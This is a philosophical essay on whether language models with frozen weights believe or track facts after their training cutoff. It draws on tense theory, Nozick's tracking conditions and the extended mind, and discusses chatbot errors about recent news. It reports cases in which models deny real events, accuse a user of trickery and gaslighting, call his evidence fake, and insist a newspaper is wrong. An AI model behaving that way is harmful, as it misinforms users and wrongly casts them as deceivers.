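David Kaplan added an argument from grammar. "Adams headed the company" seems to mean that it was once the case that Adams heads the company. If the inner part, "Adams heads the company", already contained the date December 2026, looking back to an earlier time would make no difference, so the inner part must leave the time open. Mark Richard (1982), in *Tense, Propositions, and Meanings*, replied on behalf of eternalism that tenses might operate on a sentence's meaning instead of on a proposition. The meaning, in his sense, is roughly the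 rule that determines which proposition the sentence expresses on each occasion of use. That rule can leave the time open even if every proposition the sentence expresses has a date.

Richard had already attacked temporalism with an argument about belief, which Brogaard (2017), in *Time and Tense*, sets out like this:

1. Mary believed that Nixon was president.
2. Mary still believes everything she once believed.
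3. Therefore, Mary believes that Nixon is president.

Suppose Mary once believed that Nixon was president, and she still believes what she believed then. Most people feel that it doesn't follow that she believes Nixon is president now. But if she believed an undated proposition, as temporalists hold, then she still believes that same proposition, which is just to believe that Nixon is president. So temporalists must accept the argument as valid. Eternalists can say that Mary believed, and still believes, that Nixon was president at that earlier time, which implies nothing about who she thinks is president now.

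Brogaard, a temporalist, suspects that people reject the argument because its conclusion makes Mary look foolish. She reports that most people find nothing wrong with the argument when it names Obama instead of Nixon. Faria discusses another temporalist reply, that keeping a belief means changing it to the past tense as time passes, so Mary ends up believing that Nixon was president.

The second premise is almost literally true of a bare model, though for people it is an idealization, since nobody keeps every belief. In June 2025 the model believed that Adams headed the company, its weights have not changed since, and in December 2026 it still answers "Adams". The conclusion therefore describes the model fairly and matches what it writes. Nothing in the weights changes a claim to the past tense as the months go by.

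This seems to favour the temporalist description, on which the model kept a single belief and a change in the world made it false. But an eternalist can explain the same answer. On the eternalist view, the model still believes that Adams heads the company in June 2025, which is true and will stay true. Its mistake is to infer that Adams heads the company now, by assuming that nothing has changed. A man who reads an old newspaper without checking the date could make the same mistake, even if everything he learned from it is true of the day it was printed.

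The eternalist still needs to explain where the date comes from. Brogaard raises this problem for human memory. If she sees a red car leave the scene of a crime at 15:13 on 5 January 2010, her brain is unlikely to store the exact time. It stores something more like "a red car left when I saw that crime". The problem is worse for a language model, because its training text rarely dates its claims. An eternalist could use Richard's idea about meanings to reply that the model stores no date but goes on accepting the sentence "Adams heads the company", which expresses a new proposition every time someone uses it. Accepting the sentence committed the model to a true proposition in June 2025 and commits it to a false one in December 2026.

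It may not matter much which view is right. Dever himself argued in *Eternalism, Temporalism, Neutralism* (2015) that both can accommodate all the data and that there is no serious dispute between them. In *Floating, Anchored and Future-Tensed Propositions* (2024), Orilia discusses Andrea Bonomi's view that ordinary sentences can express both kinds of proposition. On either view, the model is wrong about the company in the way a believer can be wrong.

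Still, the two descriptions suggest different behaviour. Suppose the user tells the model only that it is December 2026. A model that associates Adams with a date has a reason to answer that Adams was in charge in mid-2025 and may have left since. A model that has only the undated claim has less reason to doubt that Adams is still in charge. So experiments can partly answer whether a particular model keeps dated beliefs, even if they can't settle the nature of propositions.

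### Rip Van Winkle and the word "now"

Kaplan used the story of Rip Van Winkle, who slept for twenty years, to ask what happens to a belief when its holder loses track of time. Suppose Rip thought "Today is beautiful" on the day he fell asleep. He wakes up, assumes he has slept for one night, and says, "Yesterday was beautiful." Frege had observed that people replace "today" with "yesterday" to express the same thought about a day once it has passed. Rip does this, but his "yesterday" refers to a day twenty years after the one he means, which he slept through and which may not have been beautiful.

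If keeping the belief depends on making the right replacement, Rip has lost it. Kaplan found this strange, because Rip seems to remember the beautiful day perfectly well. Gareth Evans accepted the result and said that Rip only has the illusion of having kept his belief. John Perry sided with Kaplan, writing in *Rip Van Winkle and Other Characters* that it is "remarkably easy" to retain a belief and that Evans was quite wrong about Rip.

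Bozickovic (2014), in *Belief Retention*, also thinks that Rip keeps his belief, and supports this with a simpler case. Someone says "Today is beautiful" late on Tuesday evening and repeats it a few minutes later, without noticing that midnight has passed. It would be odd if missing midnight made her lose her belief about Tuesday. Bozickovic proposes that a belief about a day survives if that day is its only causal source and the believer continues to represent it as the same day. Rip's belief meets both conditions, although his words mean something else.

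Most of this debate concerns words like "today", but beliefs without such words can also go out of date. *The Problem of Cognitive Dynamics* remarks that philosophers tacitly assume there is no serious difficulty about keeping these beliefs, and gives as an example the belief that Barcelona is a very beautiful city. That belief would go out of date if the city became ugly. "Adams heads the company" can go out of date too, because the present tense refers to the current time, as "now" does.

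Like Rip, the language model is mistaken about how much time has passed, or at least answers as though none had. Unlike him, it has no particular day to remember. Its belief about Adams came from articles written over several years, so Bozickovic's conditions don't straightforwardly apply. Another part of Washington Irving's story offers a better comparison. Rip has slept through the American Revolution, and when he tells a crowd of villagers that he is a loyal subject of the king, they take him for a spy. It would be absurd to conclude that he has no idea what truth is, since he is sincerely trying to tell them how things are and is mistaken because his news is twenty years old.

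Telling Rip Van Winkle the date would not tell him who governs the country, but it would give him a good reason to ask. No list of dated facts could do this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* gives Perry's example of a shopper who follows a trail around a supermarket, looking for whoever is making a mess. He stops and rearranges the torn sack in his cart only when he realises that he is making the mess himself. His behaviour changes because of a belief he would express with "I", and beliefs about "now" work in the same way. A model could store a correct fact for every month up to June 2025 and still lack the belief that June 2025 is long past. A line in the system prompt that gives today's date supplies that belief for one conversation.

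### The sleeper wakes only once

Rip eventually learns about the Revolution and still remembers it the next morning, but a model with frozen weights doesn't retain corrections from one conversation to the next. If a user explains that Baker has taken over from Adams, the model may accept this and reason from it sensibly for the rest of that conversation. When another user asks in a new conversation an hour later, the model still answers "Adams".

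This is a more serious difficulty for Cappelen and Dever than dogmatic people are, because Helton's requirement concerns what believers can do with their current mechanisms and skills, and with the model's current mechanisms, no evidence will ever lead it to remove "Adams" from its weights. Developers could retrain the model to answer "Baker", but they would be changing its mechanisms from outside.

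One reply is that the requirement is an ability to revise in response to counter-evidence, and a revision that lasts an hour meets it. The model did respond to the evidence at ten o'clock. People with severe amnesia may also lose what they have just learned, and we don't usually say that they had no beliefs. An opponent could answer that amnesia damages a memory that people normally have, while a frozen model is working as designed. But it is hard to see why forgetting by design should rule out beliefs if forgetting because of damage doesn't. Cappelen and Dever would also be suspicious of a demand for lasting memory, since they warn against setting conditions on having a mind that would rule out aliens, or people who live very differently from us.

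A second reply is that the believer may be the model as it runs in a particular conversation, with its weights and context together, while the weights alone believe nothing. Smolin and Wilder already study how beliefs develop within individual instances of a model as it reasons. An instance can replace "Adams" with "Baker" and keep the new belief for as long as it exists. A drawback is that there are then millions of short-lived believers, which all start with the same mistake and cannot correct one another. This reply also makes it harder to say where the believer stops. If text in the context belongs to it, then notes that software saves and returns in later conversations arguably do too.

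Alternatively, a defender could concede that the stored claim about Adams is not a belief and still hold that the model has a concept of truth. Helton's requirement applies to each mental state separately. If the claim about Adams fails it, that claim is something less than a belief, perhaps a default assumption with which every conversation begins. But a person with one fixed idea that no evidence could change can still have a concept of truth, and the same could hold for the model. If Rip had insisted until he died that the king still ruled, his neighbours would have thought him stubborn or ill, but they could still have argued with him about whether it was true.

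## The case that the whole system, not the weights, tracks reality

Hardly anyone uses a model's weights on their own, and a product that adds a search tool can find out about Baker. Some researchers conclude that the question should be about the product. In *The Library Theorem*, Mainen (2026) writes that a model with an organised store of files is "not a transformer with a tool but a different cognitive system". A transformer is the type of network behind current language models. To decide whether the product tracks reality where the weights do not, we need a test that applies to both.

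### Four conditions for knowledge

The best-known test comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick. Nozick (1988), in *Knowledge and Scepticism*, an abridgement of a book he published in 1981, proposed that a person S knows a claim p when four conditions hold:

1. p is true.
2. S believes that p.
3. If p were false, S would not believe that p.
4. If p were true, S would believe that p.

The third condition, which philosophers call sensitivity, is that the person would not hold the belief if the world differed just enough to make it false. Suppose that at noon a man looks at a clock that stopped at noon yesterday. He correctly believes that it is noon, but he would have believed the same thing at half past twelve, so he doesn't know that it is noon. A belief formed by reading a working clock meets the condition, and *Fact-Tracking Belief and the Backward Clock* (2018) treats it as an ordinary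 case of knowledge.

Only small changes count, so the surroundings matter. Suppose Henry sees a barn while driving through the countryside. If the region is full of papier-mâché imitations, he might easily have seen one of those and taken it for a barn, so he doesn't know that this one is real. If the imitations are all in another country, he may well know. Similarly, whether a search gives knowledge depends partly on how many misleading pages there are about the subject.

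The fourth condition, adherence, requires S's belief to survive small changes that leave p true. The first two conditions require only that p is true and that S believes it. Nozick added adherence because of cases like one in which psychologists stimulate the brain of a man floating in a tank, giving him the belief that he is floating in a tank. His belief is true, and it is sensitive because he wouldn't have it outside the tank. But it fails adherence, because the psychologists could just as well have given him the opposite belief while he was still in the tank.

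Nozick takes another case from Gilbert Harman. A country's newspapers correctly report that somebody has killed the dictator, and later they all falsely deny it. One man misses the denials and goes on believing the truth. He doesn't know that the dictator was killed, because he would have believed the denials if he had seen them. A model whose training text ended between the first reports and the denials would be in his position. Nozick says that a belief tracks the truth when it meets both the sensitivity and adherence conditions.

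### Adams and Baker under the test

In the table, it is December 2026, the company is well known, and the model's training text ends in June 2025. "Believes" means only that the system gives an answer and reasons from it, which leaves the dispute about belief open.

| Claim | Weights alone | Weights plus today's date | Weights plus a search that the system runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dated: "In 2024 Adams headed the company" | Pass. A different head in 2024 would have meant different articles and different weights. | Pass, for the same reason. The date adds nothing. | Pass, unless the search turns up misleading pages about 2024. |
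| Undated: the answer to "Who heads the company?" | Fail. The answer "Adams" is false. | Fail. The system either answers "Adams" or gives no name, so it has no true belief about who is in charge. | Pass. If Baker were not in charge, current pages would give another name, and so would the system. |

The weights pass the test on the dated claim only because the company is well known. If only three articles had mentioned a small firm's director, a slightly different selection of training text might have left her out, so the model's belief about her would fail adherence even if it were true.

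The undated claim is false in December because Adams no longer leads the company. It was true in January 2026, but the model would have given the same answer if he had already left. It was right by luck, as a stopped clock can be, though its answer stays right for longer because companies don't change leaders often.

Today's date gives the model a reason to doubt that Adams is still in charge, and a rough idea of how much to doubt it. If chief executives left at a constant rate after an average of five years, the chance that Adams had gone would be about 10% after half a year and 26% after a year and a half. The model could lower its confidence to match, but it would do so just as much if Adams had stayed, so it still wouldn't be tracking who heads the company. All it now tracks is the date, because the product's software reads a clock.

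When the system can search, its answer can depend on pages that people wrote after the change. *Knowledge as Fact-Tracking True Belief* defends a version of tracking that focuses on whether a person's reasons are sensitive to the facts. This helps separate good search results from bad ones. An announcement that Baker has taken over is a sensitive reason, since it wouldn't exist if the company had kept Adams. A 2024 profile of Adams would exist either way, so a system that finds only the profile fails the test even though it searched.

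A line that somebody types into the system prompt is a sensitive reason only while somebody maintains it. If an employee adds "Baker heads the company" in April 2026 and nobody looks at it again, the product gives the right answer until Baker leaves, when the line becomes outdated like the weights.

The weights don't fail on every undated claim, however. "Everest is higher than K2" is about the present too, but a collapse of Everest since June 2025 would be an enormous change to the world. The smallest change that would make the claim false is probably a difference in the mountains long ago. Surveyors would then have measured different heights, and the weights would be different. So the weights arguably track this claim. They can't track a fact that could easily have changed since training ended, such as who runs a company.

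### What the weights have the function of indicating

Nozick's test is for knowledge, and someone who lacks knowledge can still have a false belief. The test therefore doesn't settle whether anything inside the model is about the company at all, even wrongly. Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan both answer such questions by asking what a state is for. *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out their accounts.

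In Dretske's account, a ringing doorbell indicates that someone is at the door if, in that neighbourhood, doorbells ring only when someone is there. If people started making doorbells out of nuts, and squirrels began to set them off, the ringing would no longer indicate a visitor. This means that a state can't falsely indicate something. To allow for error, Dretske proposed that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. It gets this function from a process, such as learning, that selected it because it indicated that thing. If circumstances change after the learning is over, the state can occur when that thing is absent, and so misrepresent.

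Dretske's account describes stale answers rather well. Journalists were writing about the man who ran the company, so training strengthened whatever internal state leads the model to write "Adams". In December 2026 the same state produces an error. On this account, the error doesn't suggest that the model represents nothing, since a state can be wrong only if it has something to indicate.

But the function is hard to specify. Dretske illustrates the difficulty with ocean bacteria that carry tiny magnets. The magnets pull them toward magnetic north and so down into low-oxygen sediment, where they thrive. Someone who holds a bar magnet above them can draw them up into water with more oxygen, which kills them. The bacteria's own magnets have then failed if their function is to indicate low-oxygen sediment, but not if it is to indicate magnetic north. Both lay in the same direction while the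 bacteria evolved, so their evolutionary history doesn't settle which function the magnets have. For the same reason, the first stage of training does little to settle whether "Adams" indicates who was in charge when journalists wrote or who is in charge now.

Dretske's remedy was to require that a creature be able to keep learning new ways to detect the same thing, so that no fixed list of cues could replace the thing itself as what the state represents. Barry Loewer objected that the list is complete once the creature dies and stops learning. For frozen weights, it is complete when training ends. Dretske's strict notion of indication also fits badly with training text, which contains many errors and old articles, so the state for "Adams" would never have matched the facts perfectly.

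Millikan doesn't require such reliability. In her account, a signal's meaning depends on what had to be true for its user, which she calls the consumer, to use it successfully in the past. When a beaver slaps its tail on the water, other beavers dive. Diving helped them only when there was danger, so the slap means danger, no matter how many slaps are false alarms. Nothing in the slap specifies a time, but a slap at noon warns of danger at noon.

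For a language model, the answer then depends on who or what the consumer is. In the first stage of training, the rest of the network uses the state to predict the next word, and it succeeds when the prediction matches what the writer wrote. For an article from 2015, this meant naming Adams's predecessor. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) accepts that weights get their function from helping to make these predictions, and argues that models build internal representations of their subject matter because these improve the predictions. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) is more doubtful, and says it is arguably difficult to find a function involving the world in this stage of training.

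Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, focus instead on post-training. They call next-token prediction the model's proximate function, meaning its immediate task, and argue that a model can also acquire the ultimate function of producing true statements when human raters judge its answers for truthfulness. A model that gives a false answer then fails at one of its functions. They add that a model can have this function without often fulfilling it. Prey animals, for example, frequently react to predators that aren't there, because a false alarm does them less harm than missing a real predator.

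If post-training gave the weights any function concerning the company, it was probably to indicate who heads it when someone asks, rather than who headed it at some earlier date. A rater who asked in the autumn of 2025 who headed the company would have wanted the name of whoever headed it that day. As with the beaver's slap, the time of the answer determined which date it was about. On this reading, "Adams" in December 2026 is a false representation of the present, not a true one of June 2025.

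The evidence for that reading is weak, because Adams was in charge both when the articles appeared and when the rater asked. The rater's scores could have favored one function over the other only on facts that changed between those two times. A developer could instead reward answers such as "As of June 2025, Adams headed the company", which would give the weights the function of reporting the past, and they could perform it for as long as anyone kept them.

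Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest, more tentatively, that a prompt can also give a model a function for one conversation, for instance by requiring truthful answers. Someone who asks who the current chief executive is and supplies a search tool may be creating such a function, which would belong to the system in that conversation.

### Otto's notebook and the search tool

Calling the model and its search tool one system is easier than showing that the system has beliefs of its own. The classic argument, which is about people, comes from *The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998). The paper proposes that when part of the world does a job we would readily call cognitive if it happened in the head, that part belongs to the cognitive process. Tetris players, for example, can turn a falling shape on the screen in about 300 milliseconds, including the time to select the button, whereas turning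 it in imagination takes about 1,000. They use the button partly to find out whether the shape fits.

Clark and Chalmers's main example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook. He hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, looks up the address in his notebook, and walks to 53rd Street. Inga hears about the same exhibition, remembers the address, and walks there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled the address. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he looked it up, since his notebook does for him what memory does for her. A twin of Otto whose notebook gave the address as 51st Street would have a different belief, even if the two men's brains and bodies were identical.

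They name four features that make the notebook count:

1. Otto rarely acts without consulting it where it would be relevant.
2. He can get at the information without difficulty.
3. He automatically accepts what he finds there.
4. He consciously accepted the information at some time in the past, and it is in the notebook for that reason.

They are unsure whether the last is necessary, because people may acquire some beliefs without ever consciously accepting them.

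Ease of access is a matter of speed, according to Khan and Lipizzi (2026), in *Memory in the Loop*. If memory may take up at most a share β of the total time, a step of reasoning takes r seconds, and a lookup takes c seconds, then the number of lookups a system can afford per step is

f = β / (1 − β) × r / c

If lookups may take up 10% of the total time and each step lasts one second, a store inside the same program allows about 953 lookups per step, and a typical store reached over a network allows 0.36. A web search that took one second would allow one lookup every nine steps. Khan and Lipizzi therefore treat a networked store as an external tool. But they also classify Otto's notebook, which takes him seconds to open, as slow, and still call it extended long-term memory. So slowness may rule out web search as working memory without ruling it out as long-term memory.

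Constant use is harder to establish. In Khan and Lipizzi's own tests, agents (models that work through a task in steps) saved up to 17 items in a fast store and then read from it only once per run. Mainen had an older model, GPT-4o-mini, look up entries in an indexed store. It was right every time when the entries were plain numbers, but in 27% of trials when they were 200 encyclopedia facts on familiar subjects. In most of the trials with encyclopedia facts, it used up its allowance of text without opening a single page of entries. Mainen's explanation is that the model kept generating answers from its training. The same could happen when a model is asked who heads a famous company, since that is also a familiar subject.

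The condition about automatic acceptance fits a notebook better than the web. Otto can trust his notebook because he wrote it, but strangers write web pages, and a system that automatically accepted them would accept hoaxes too. The more carefully a system evaluates its search results, the less it resembles Otto. Clark and Chalmers thought the Internet was "likely to fail on multiple counts" for most users.

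The system has never come across Baker before, so it can't have accepted in the past that Baker was in charge. Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened his notebook, but it would be odd to say the system believed Baker was in charge before it searched the web. A web search is more like seeing something for the first time than remembering it. The notes that some products save from earlier conversations are much closer to Otto's notebook.

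A search tool has an advantage over Otto's notebook because it can look up current information, while the notebook stays the same until someone changes it. The real Museum of Modern Art moved to Queens in 2002 and stayed there for two years while builders worked on its Manhattan home. If Otto had relied on an address he wrote down in 2001, he would have gone to a building site. His notebook was part of his memory, if Clark and Chalmers are right, but it would have been out of date in the same way that frozen weights are. So showing that a store of information is part of a mind doesn't show that the mind keeps up with the world.

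A different part of their paper gives the system view more support. Clark and Chalmers distinguish things that affect a belief through its history from things that affect it here and now. The weights are connected to Adams only through history, by way of articles people wrote before the cutoff. A page in the context affects the answer here and now, so changing the name on the page can change what the model writes next. In a footnote, they wonder whether philosophers should have asked "must mind be in the present?" instead of whether it must be in the head.

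Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa object that a connection between a mind and an object, however close, can't make the object part of the mind. Khan and Lipizzi concede that measurements of speed can't refute this, and claim only that a fast store plays the same role as working memory. The objection matters for who has the belief about Baker, but much less for whether the system tracks reality. Someone who reads a newspaper every morning keeps up with the news whether or not the newspaper is part of her mind.

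### Where sensitivity goes wrong

*Is Knowledge Safe?* (Baumann 2008) discusses a well-known counterexample to Nozick's third condition, one of several, that Nozick raised himself. A grandmother sees that her visiting grandson is well. If he were ill, the family would tell her he was fine to spare her the worry, and she would believe them. Her belief is not sensitive, yet she knows he is well because she is looking at him. Nozick's solution was to hold the method fixed. If the boy were ill and she judged by looking at him, she wouldn't believe he was well. Similarly, when a system reaches a claim by searching, we should ask what the search would have returned if the facts had been different.

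Saul Kripke's example is more awkward for the tracking account. Peg sees a real red barn in a district with many imitation barns, none of which could be red. If there were no red barn in front of her, she wouldn't think there was one, so on that account she knows that there is a red barn. But if there were no barn at all, she might be looking at a white imitation and think it was a barn, so she doesn't know that there is a barn. It seems absurd that she could know the first without knowing the second. Defenders of tracking reply that she recognises the barn partly by its colour, and that if we hold this method fixed, she knows both.

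Knowledge based on past experience is a harder case here. A woman leaves a glass of ice in the hot sun and goes indoors. Hours later she surely knows the ice has melted, but if it somehow hadn't, she would still believe it had. A bare model infers everything it writes about the present from old evidence in the same way. If we say she knows, we can't say a model never knows anything about the present just because nobody has updated it.

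Some philosophers prefer a condition called safety, which requires roughly that a belief could not easily have been false. The woman's belief is safe. In January 2026 the model's belief that Adams headed the company wasn't sensitive, but it may have been safe if the board hadn't considered replacing him. Under safety, more of what the weights store about the present counts as knowledge, especially in the first months after the cutoff and about things that seldom change. The system still needs a search tool to know facts that could easily have changed, but the contrast between weights and system is less sharp than in the table. By December 2026 the belief about Adams is false, so it isn't knowledge under either condition.

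### What the model itself gains

Shanahan holds that access to Wikipedia changes nothing for the model inside a system, but he accepts that it at least makes sense to ask whether the whole system has beliefs. He considers it a category error to ask this of a bare model. Yet he contrasts even the whole system with Alice, who checks on Wikipedia which country lies south of Rwanda. In his view, more happens to Alice than an update to the word sequences she expects, because she shares a world with other language users.

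A supporter of the system view can agree that the model gains no access of its own to the world. Parts often lack abilities that the whole has. A person can see a barn, though nobody thinks that a patch of their visual cortex can see it. If the product as a whole answers "Baker" because Baker is in charge, the fact that the weights alone would have produced "Adams" is no objection to the system view.

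This reply shows that the system can track reality, but not that it has a concept of truth. A thermometer tracks the temperature without having any concepts. A short program that copies whatever name follows "chief executive" on a company's website would track who heads the company, probably better than many chatbots. Nozick lists belief as a separate condition for knowledge, so he never suggested that tracking alone was enough. If the product had no grasp of truth before, adding a search tool can't give it one, unless that grasp lies in how the product uses the search results.

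Unlike the copying program, the language model has a way to deal with pages that disagree. It may recognise that one page is older, that another is a joke, or that a third describes a different company with a similar name. These judgements depend on the weights, so people who want to talk only about the whole system still need to know what the weights represent and how they affect the model's response to evidence.

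### When a system may or may not search

Suppose a product searches in nine out of ten conversations about the company and answers from its weights in the tenth. If we hold the method fixed, the nine answers that came from a search track the facts and the tenth does not, just as a man who usually reads a working clock and sometimes guesses knows the time only when he has read the clock. This seems to answer the complaint that such a product tracks nothing reliably because its user may see the same confident sentence in every case.

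But whether the product passes the sensitivity test depends on how we describe its method. *Methods and how to individuate them* (Becker 2012) argues that sensitivity must be relative to a method and discusses how hard it is to say where one method ends and another begins. The product passes if its method is "search the web", but it can fail if its method is "search when the answer seems uncertain, and otherwise rely on the weights", which is often the more accurate description. The second method gives a model least reason to search where its training text was most unanimous, so the model could miss a sudden change to a well-known fact. Experiments would have to measure how often models fail to search.

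Even a system that does search can fail to track reality. *Methods Matter* cites Nozick's separate rule for people who use several methods at once, which he introduced with the example of a father whose son is on trial. The father believes his son is innocent, partly because the court has seen conclusive proof and partly because he has faith in him. If the son were guilty, there would be no such proof, but the father would still believe he was innocent. His faith outweighs the evidence, so he doesn't know his son is innocent, even though he has seen the proof.

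A product that searched in January 2026 and found a page naming Adams would be in a similar position. Its weights and the page would agree, and its answer would be correct. Whether it knew the answer would depend on what it would have written if the page had named Baker. If it would still have written "Adams", the search made no difference to the answer.

Developers can at least let ordinary code, rather than the model, decide when to search. Khan and Lipizzi tested a guard written in such code, which checks a store before each action to see whether the agent has already taken it. The agents repeated none of 12 actions when the store was fast, but an average of 7.2 when a 110-millisecond delay made every lookup time out. A product could use similar code to run a search before every answer about the present. It could then keep up with changes at the company even with very old weights, provided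 those weights led the model to believe a recent page over what it had learned in training.

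## What models say about events after their training

A product keeps up with changes at the company only if it searches when it needs to and then relies on what it finds. Chatbots have failed at both. Suppose someone asks in December 2026 whether Baker has replaced Adams, and the model's training text ends in June 2025. Without newer information, the model's reply usually takes one of four forms:

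- It states the old fact as current: "Adams heads the company."
- It denies the event: "No, Baker has not replaced Adams."
- It invents details: "Yes, Baker took over in August 2025 after a merger."
- It admits that it may be out of date: "Adams headed the company in June 2025, but that may have changed."

Stating the old fact and denying the event are both stale answers, because both were correct until March 2026. The invented answer was never correct. The admission includes a claim with a date attached and a warning, and it stays true.

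An old fact stated as current is the easiest of these to miss. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked Meta's Llama 3.1 whether factory workers with 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood needed intervention. The model relied on older, less protective American thresholds and gave no sign that the rules had changed. The European Union had made exactly this level its limit in February 2024, two months after the model's stated cutoff.

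Denials attract more attention, because the user already knows about the event and the model contradicts them.

### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who had access a day early, told the model that the year was 2025, but it insisted that it was 2024. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that the model's main training data ran only through 2024, that it had no internet connection at first, and that it accused Karpathy of trickery and gaslighting. VOI's *Gemini 3 Surprised Now 2025, This Is The Cause* reports that it called his evidence fake images and engineered search results.

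Gemini 3 disputed that the year was 2025 while its search tool was off. Once it could search, it accepted the date and apologised. BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*, a reprint of TechCrunch's report, quotes it as writing, "I am suffering from a massive case of temporal shock right now."

This looks like surprise in Davidson's sense, though the wording alone is weak evidence of it. Karpathy's proof didn't change the model's answer, but the model's own search did. Giving the search more weight isn't unreasonable in itself, because a user can forge a screenshot more easily than the results of a search the model runs. The mistake was too much confidence in the year, which made forgery seem the more likely explanation.

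Turning on search didn't entirely solve the problem. In *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, the blogger jefftk (2026) asked Gemini 3 Pro in February 2026 who led the Department of War. The model correctly named Pete Hegseth, but its reasoning, the text it generates before its answer, cited the 2026 dates and mentions of a second Trump term in the search results as a sign of "alternate reality or satire". For a question about the vice president hosting a talk show, the reasoning described the search results as almost certainly simulated. The prompt gave the date as 12 February 2026, and the reasoning treated even that as evidence that someone was testing the model.

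According to jefftk, the model nearly always reached a reasonable answer. Its answers followed the current pages, so it would do well on a tracking test. But if its reasoning fairly reflects what produced the answers, it named Hegseth roughly as a reader might name the ruler of a kingdom in a novel. Helton's distinction between believing something and merely supposing it fits this case better than it fits an ordinary stale answer.

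### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

On 3 January 2026 the United States captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. Within hours Brian Barrett, the executive editor of Wired, asked ChatGPT, Perplexity, Claude and Google's Gemini about it.

ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." It denied that the United States had invaded Venezuela and suggested that the confusion might come from sensational headlines, misinformation on social media, or sanctions and rhetoric mistaken for military action. Perplexity also replied that there had been no invasion, that Maduro "remains the Venezuelan president as of late 2025", and that any sensational claims probably came from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios. Marcus reports that Claude and Gemini didn't make this mistake.

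CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), an article by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, calls Perplexity's answer technically accurate because it gave the date of its information. This is generous, because the date was attached to the claim that Maduro was still president, while the sentence saying there had been no invasion was undated and false. CJR's main complaint, that the reply implied someone had misled the user, is right however one reads the date.

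Three days after the capture, the philosopher Earp asked ChatGPT why the Venezuelan opposition leader María Corina Machado had received the 2025 Nobel Peace Prize (*Who won the Nobel Peace Prize?*, 2026). ChatGPT answered that she hadn't. It used an older fact to explain away the newer one, saying he was probably thinking of the European Parliament's Sakharov Prize, which she had in fact shared in 2024. When Earp pasted in a sentence from the New York Times that mentioned her Nobel, ChatGPT replied that the newspaper was wrong and should correct the error.

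### Frozen weights or a missing search?

Wired described the denials as "expected behavior" because the version of ChatGPT it used had a training cutoff of September 2024. Marcus also blames the frozen model, and he regards everything added to it as a patch. The Tow Center disagrees. When it asked ChatGPT Wired's question on 5 January, ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days. If the cutoff were the cause, CJR argues, ChatGPT's answers would have been out of date every time, so the fault must be in how it decides whether to search.

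Searching takes computing power and makes users wait, so most products don't do it for every question. Software triggers a search based on the question's wording and context, and companies don't disclose how this works. A Perplexity spokesperson told Wired that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and so used fewer resources on it. CJR concludes that a company that advertises live search but doesn't use it on a plain question about the news has sold a defective product.

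The Tow Center asked ChatGPT a single question two days later, on 5 January. OpenAI had apparently patched the problem by the time Marcus tried ChatGPT, a couple of hours after he read about the denials. If so, the correct answer the Tow Center received may reflect a repair for this one topic, and we could learn little from it about how consistently ChatGPT triggers a search. It would still support the Tow Center's main point, because a repair that quick almost certainly did not change the weights.

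But the lack of a search can't explain every denial. Republic World (2026) published another test on 5 January, in which Gemini, Grok and Perplexity confirmed the capture. ChatGPT drew on news articles and social media posts about it, but presented them as speculative and rejected the premise. The newspaper sentence that Earp pasted in had no effect either.

Marcus and the Tow Center are partly answering different questions. The frozen weights explain why ChatGPT had no news of the capture without a search, and the software that controls when it searches may explain why it didn't look. Changing either would probably have produced the right answer. Neither explains why ChatGPT wrote "That didn't happen" instead of writing that it had no report of such an event. One likely factor is that a model treats its training cutoff as the present, which makes later news look implausible.

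Larger tests support the Tow Center's view of how much search matters. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots over fourteen days in February 2026 on 2,100 multiple-choice questions drawn from same-day BBC stories. With search, Gemini 3 Flash was right 95.6% of the time, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4% and GPT-5 85.0%. Without search, accuracy fell to between 51% and 61%. Random guessing among the five options would give 20%, so older knowledge still helps a good deal in guessing the news.

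More than 70% of the errors came from finding the wrong page or no useful page. When a chatbot found the right page, it almost always extracted the right answer. But the test conditions were favourable. The BBC is easy to find on the web, and accuracy fell by 16% to 17% on average when the chatbots had to answer in their own words. A multiple-choice question about a detail also gives a chatbot little chance to deny that the event took place.

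### Why a cutoff is not one date

Stated cutoffs are imprecise, and Pęzik and colleagues measured how well they match the events models can answer questions about. They collected about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025, used a language model to turn them into about 8,400 candidate questions, and checked these by hand. They kept 1,713 questions, about seven for each week, that nobody could have answered reliably before the event, such as who was shot outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024.

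They told each model to answer briefly and to write "I don't know" if it didn't know. A second language model scored the answers from 0 to 2 by comparing them with the reference answer, and its scores agreed well with those of two people on a sample of 500 questions. They then put the scores in order of the events' dates and used an algorithm to find the points where the average changed. It looks for the division into segments that makes this total smallest:

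Σ (cost of each segment) + β × (number of changepoints)

A segment's cost is high when its scores are far from their average, and β is a penalty for each split. Suppose the scores are 2, 2, 2, 0, 0, 0 and the cost is the sum of squared distances from the average. As one segment, they have an average of 1 and a cost of 6. Splitting them in the middle reduces the cost to 0 but adds β, so the algorithm splits them if β is less than 6. Because it can split the scores several times, it can find a gradual or stepped decline as well as a single sharp drop.

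It found two changepoints for many models. The last column below gives the share of questions that each model declined to answer or evaded, among those about events after its last changepoint.

| Model | Cutoff the developer states | Cutoff the model states | Changepoints found | Declined afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | November 2024 | October 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 | 77% |
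| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | July 2024 | March 2024, June 2024 | 99% |
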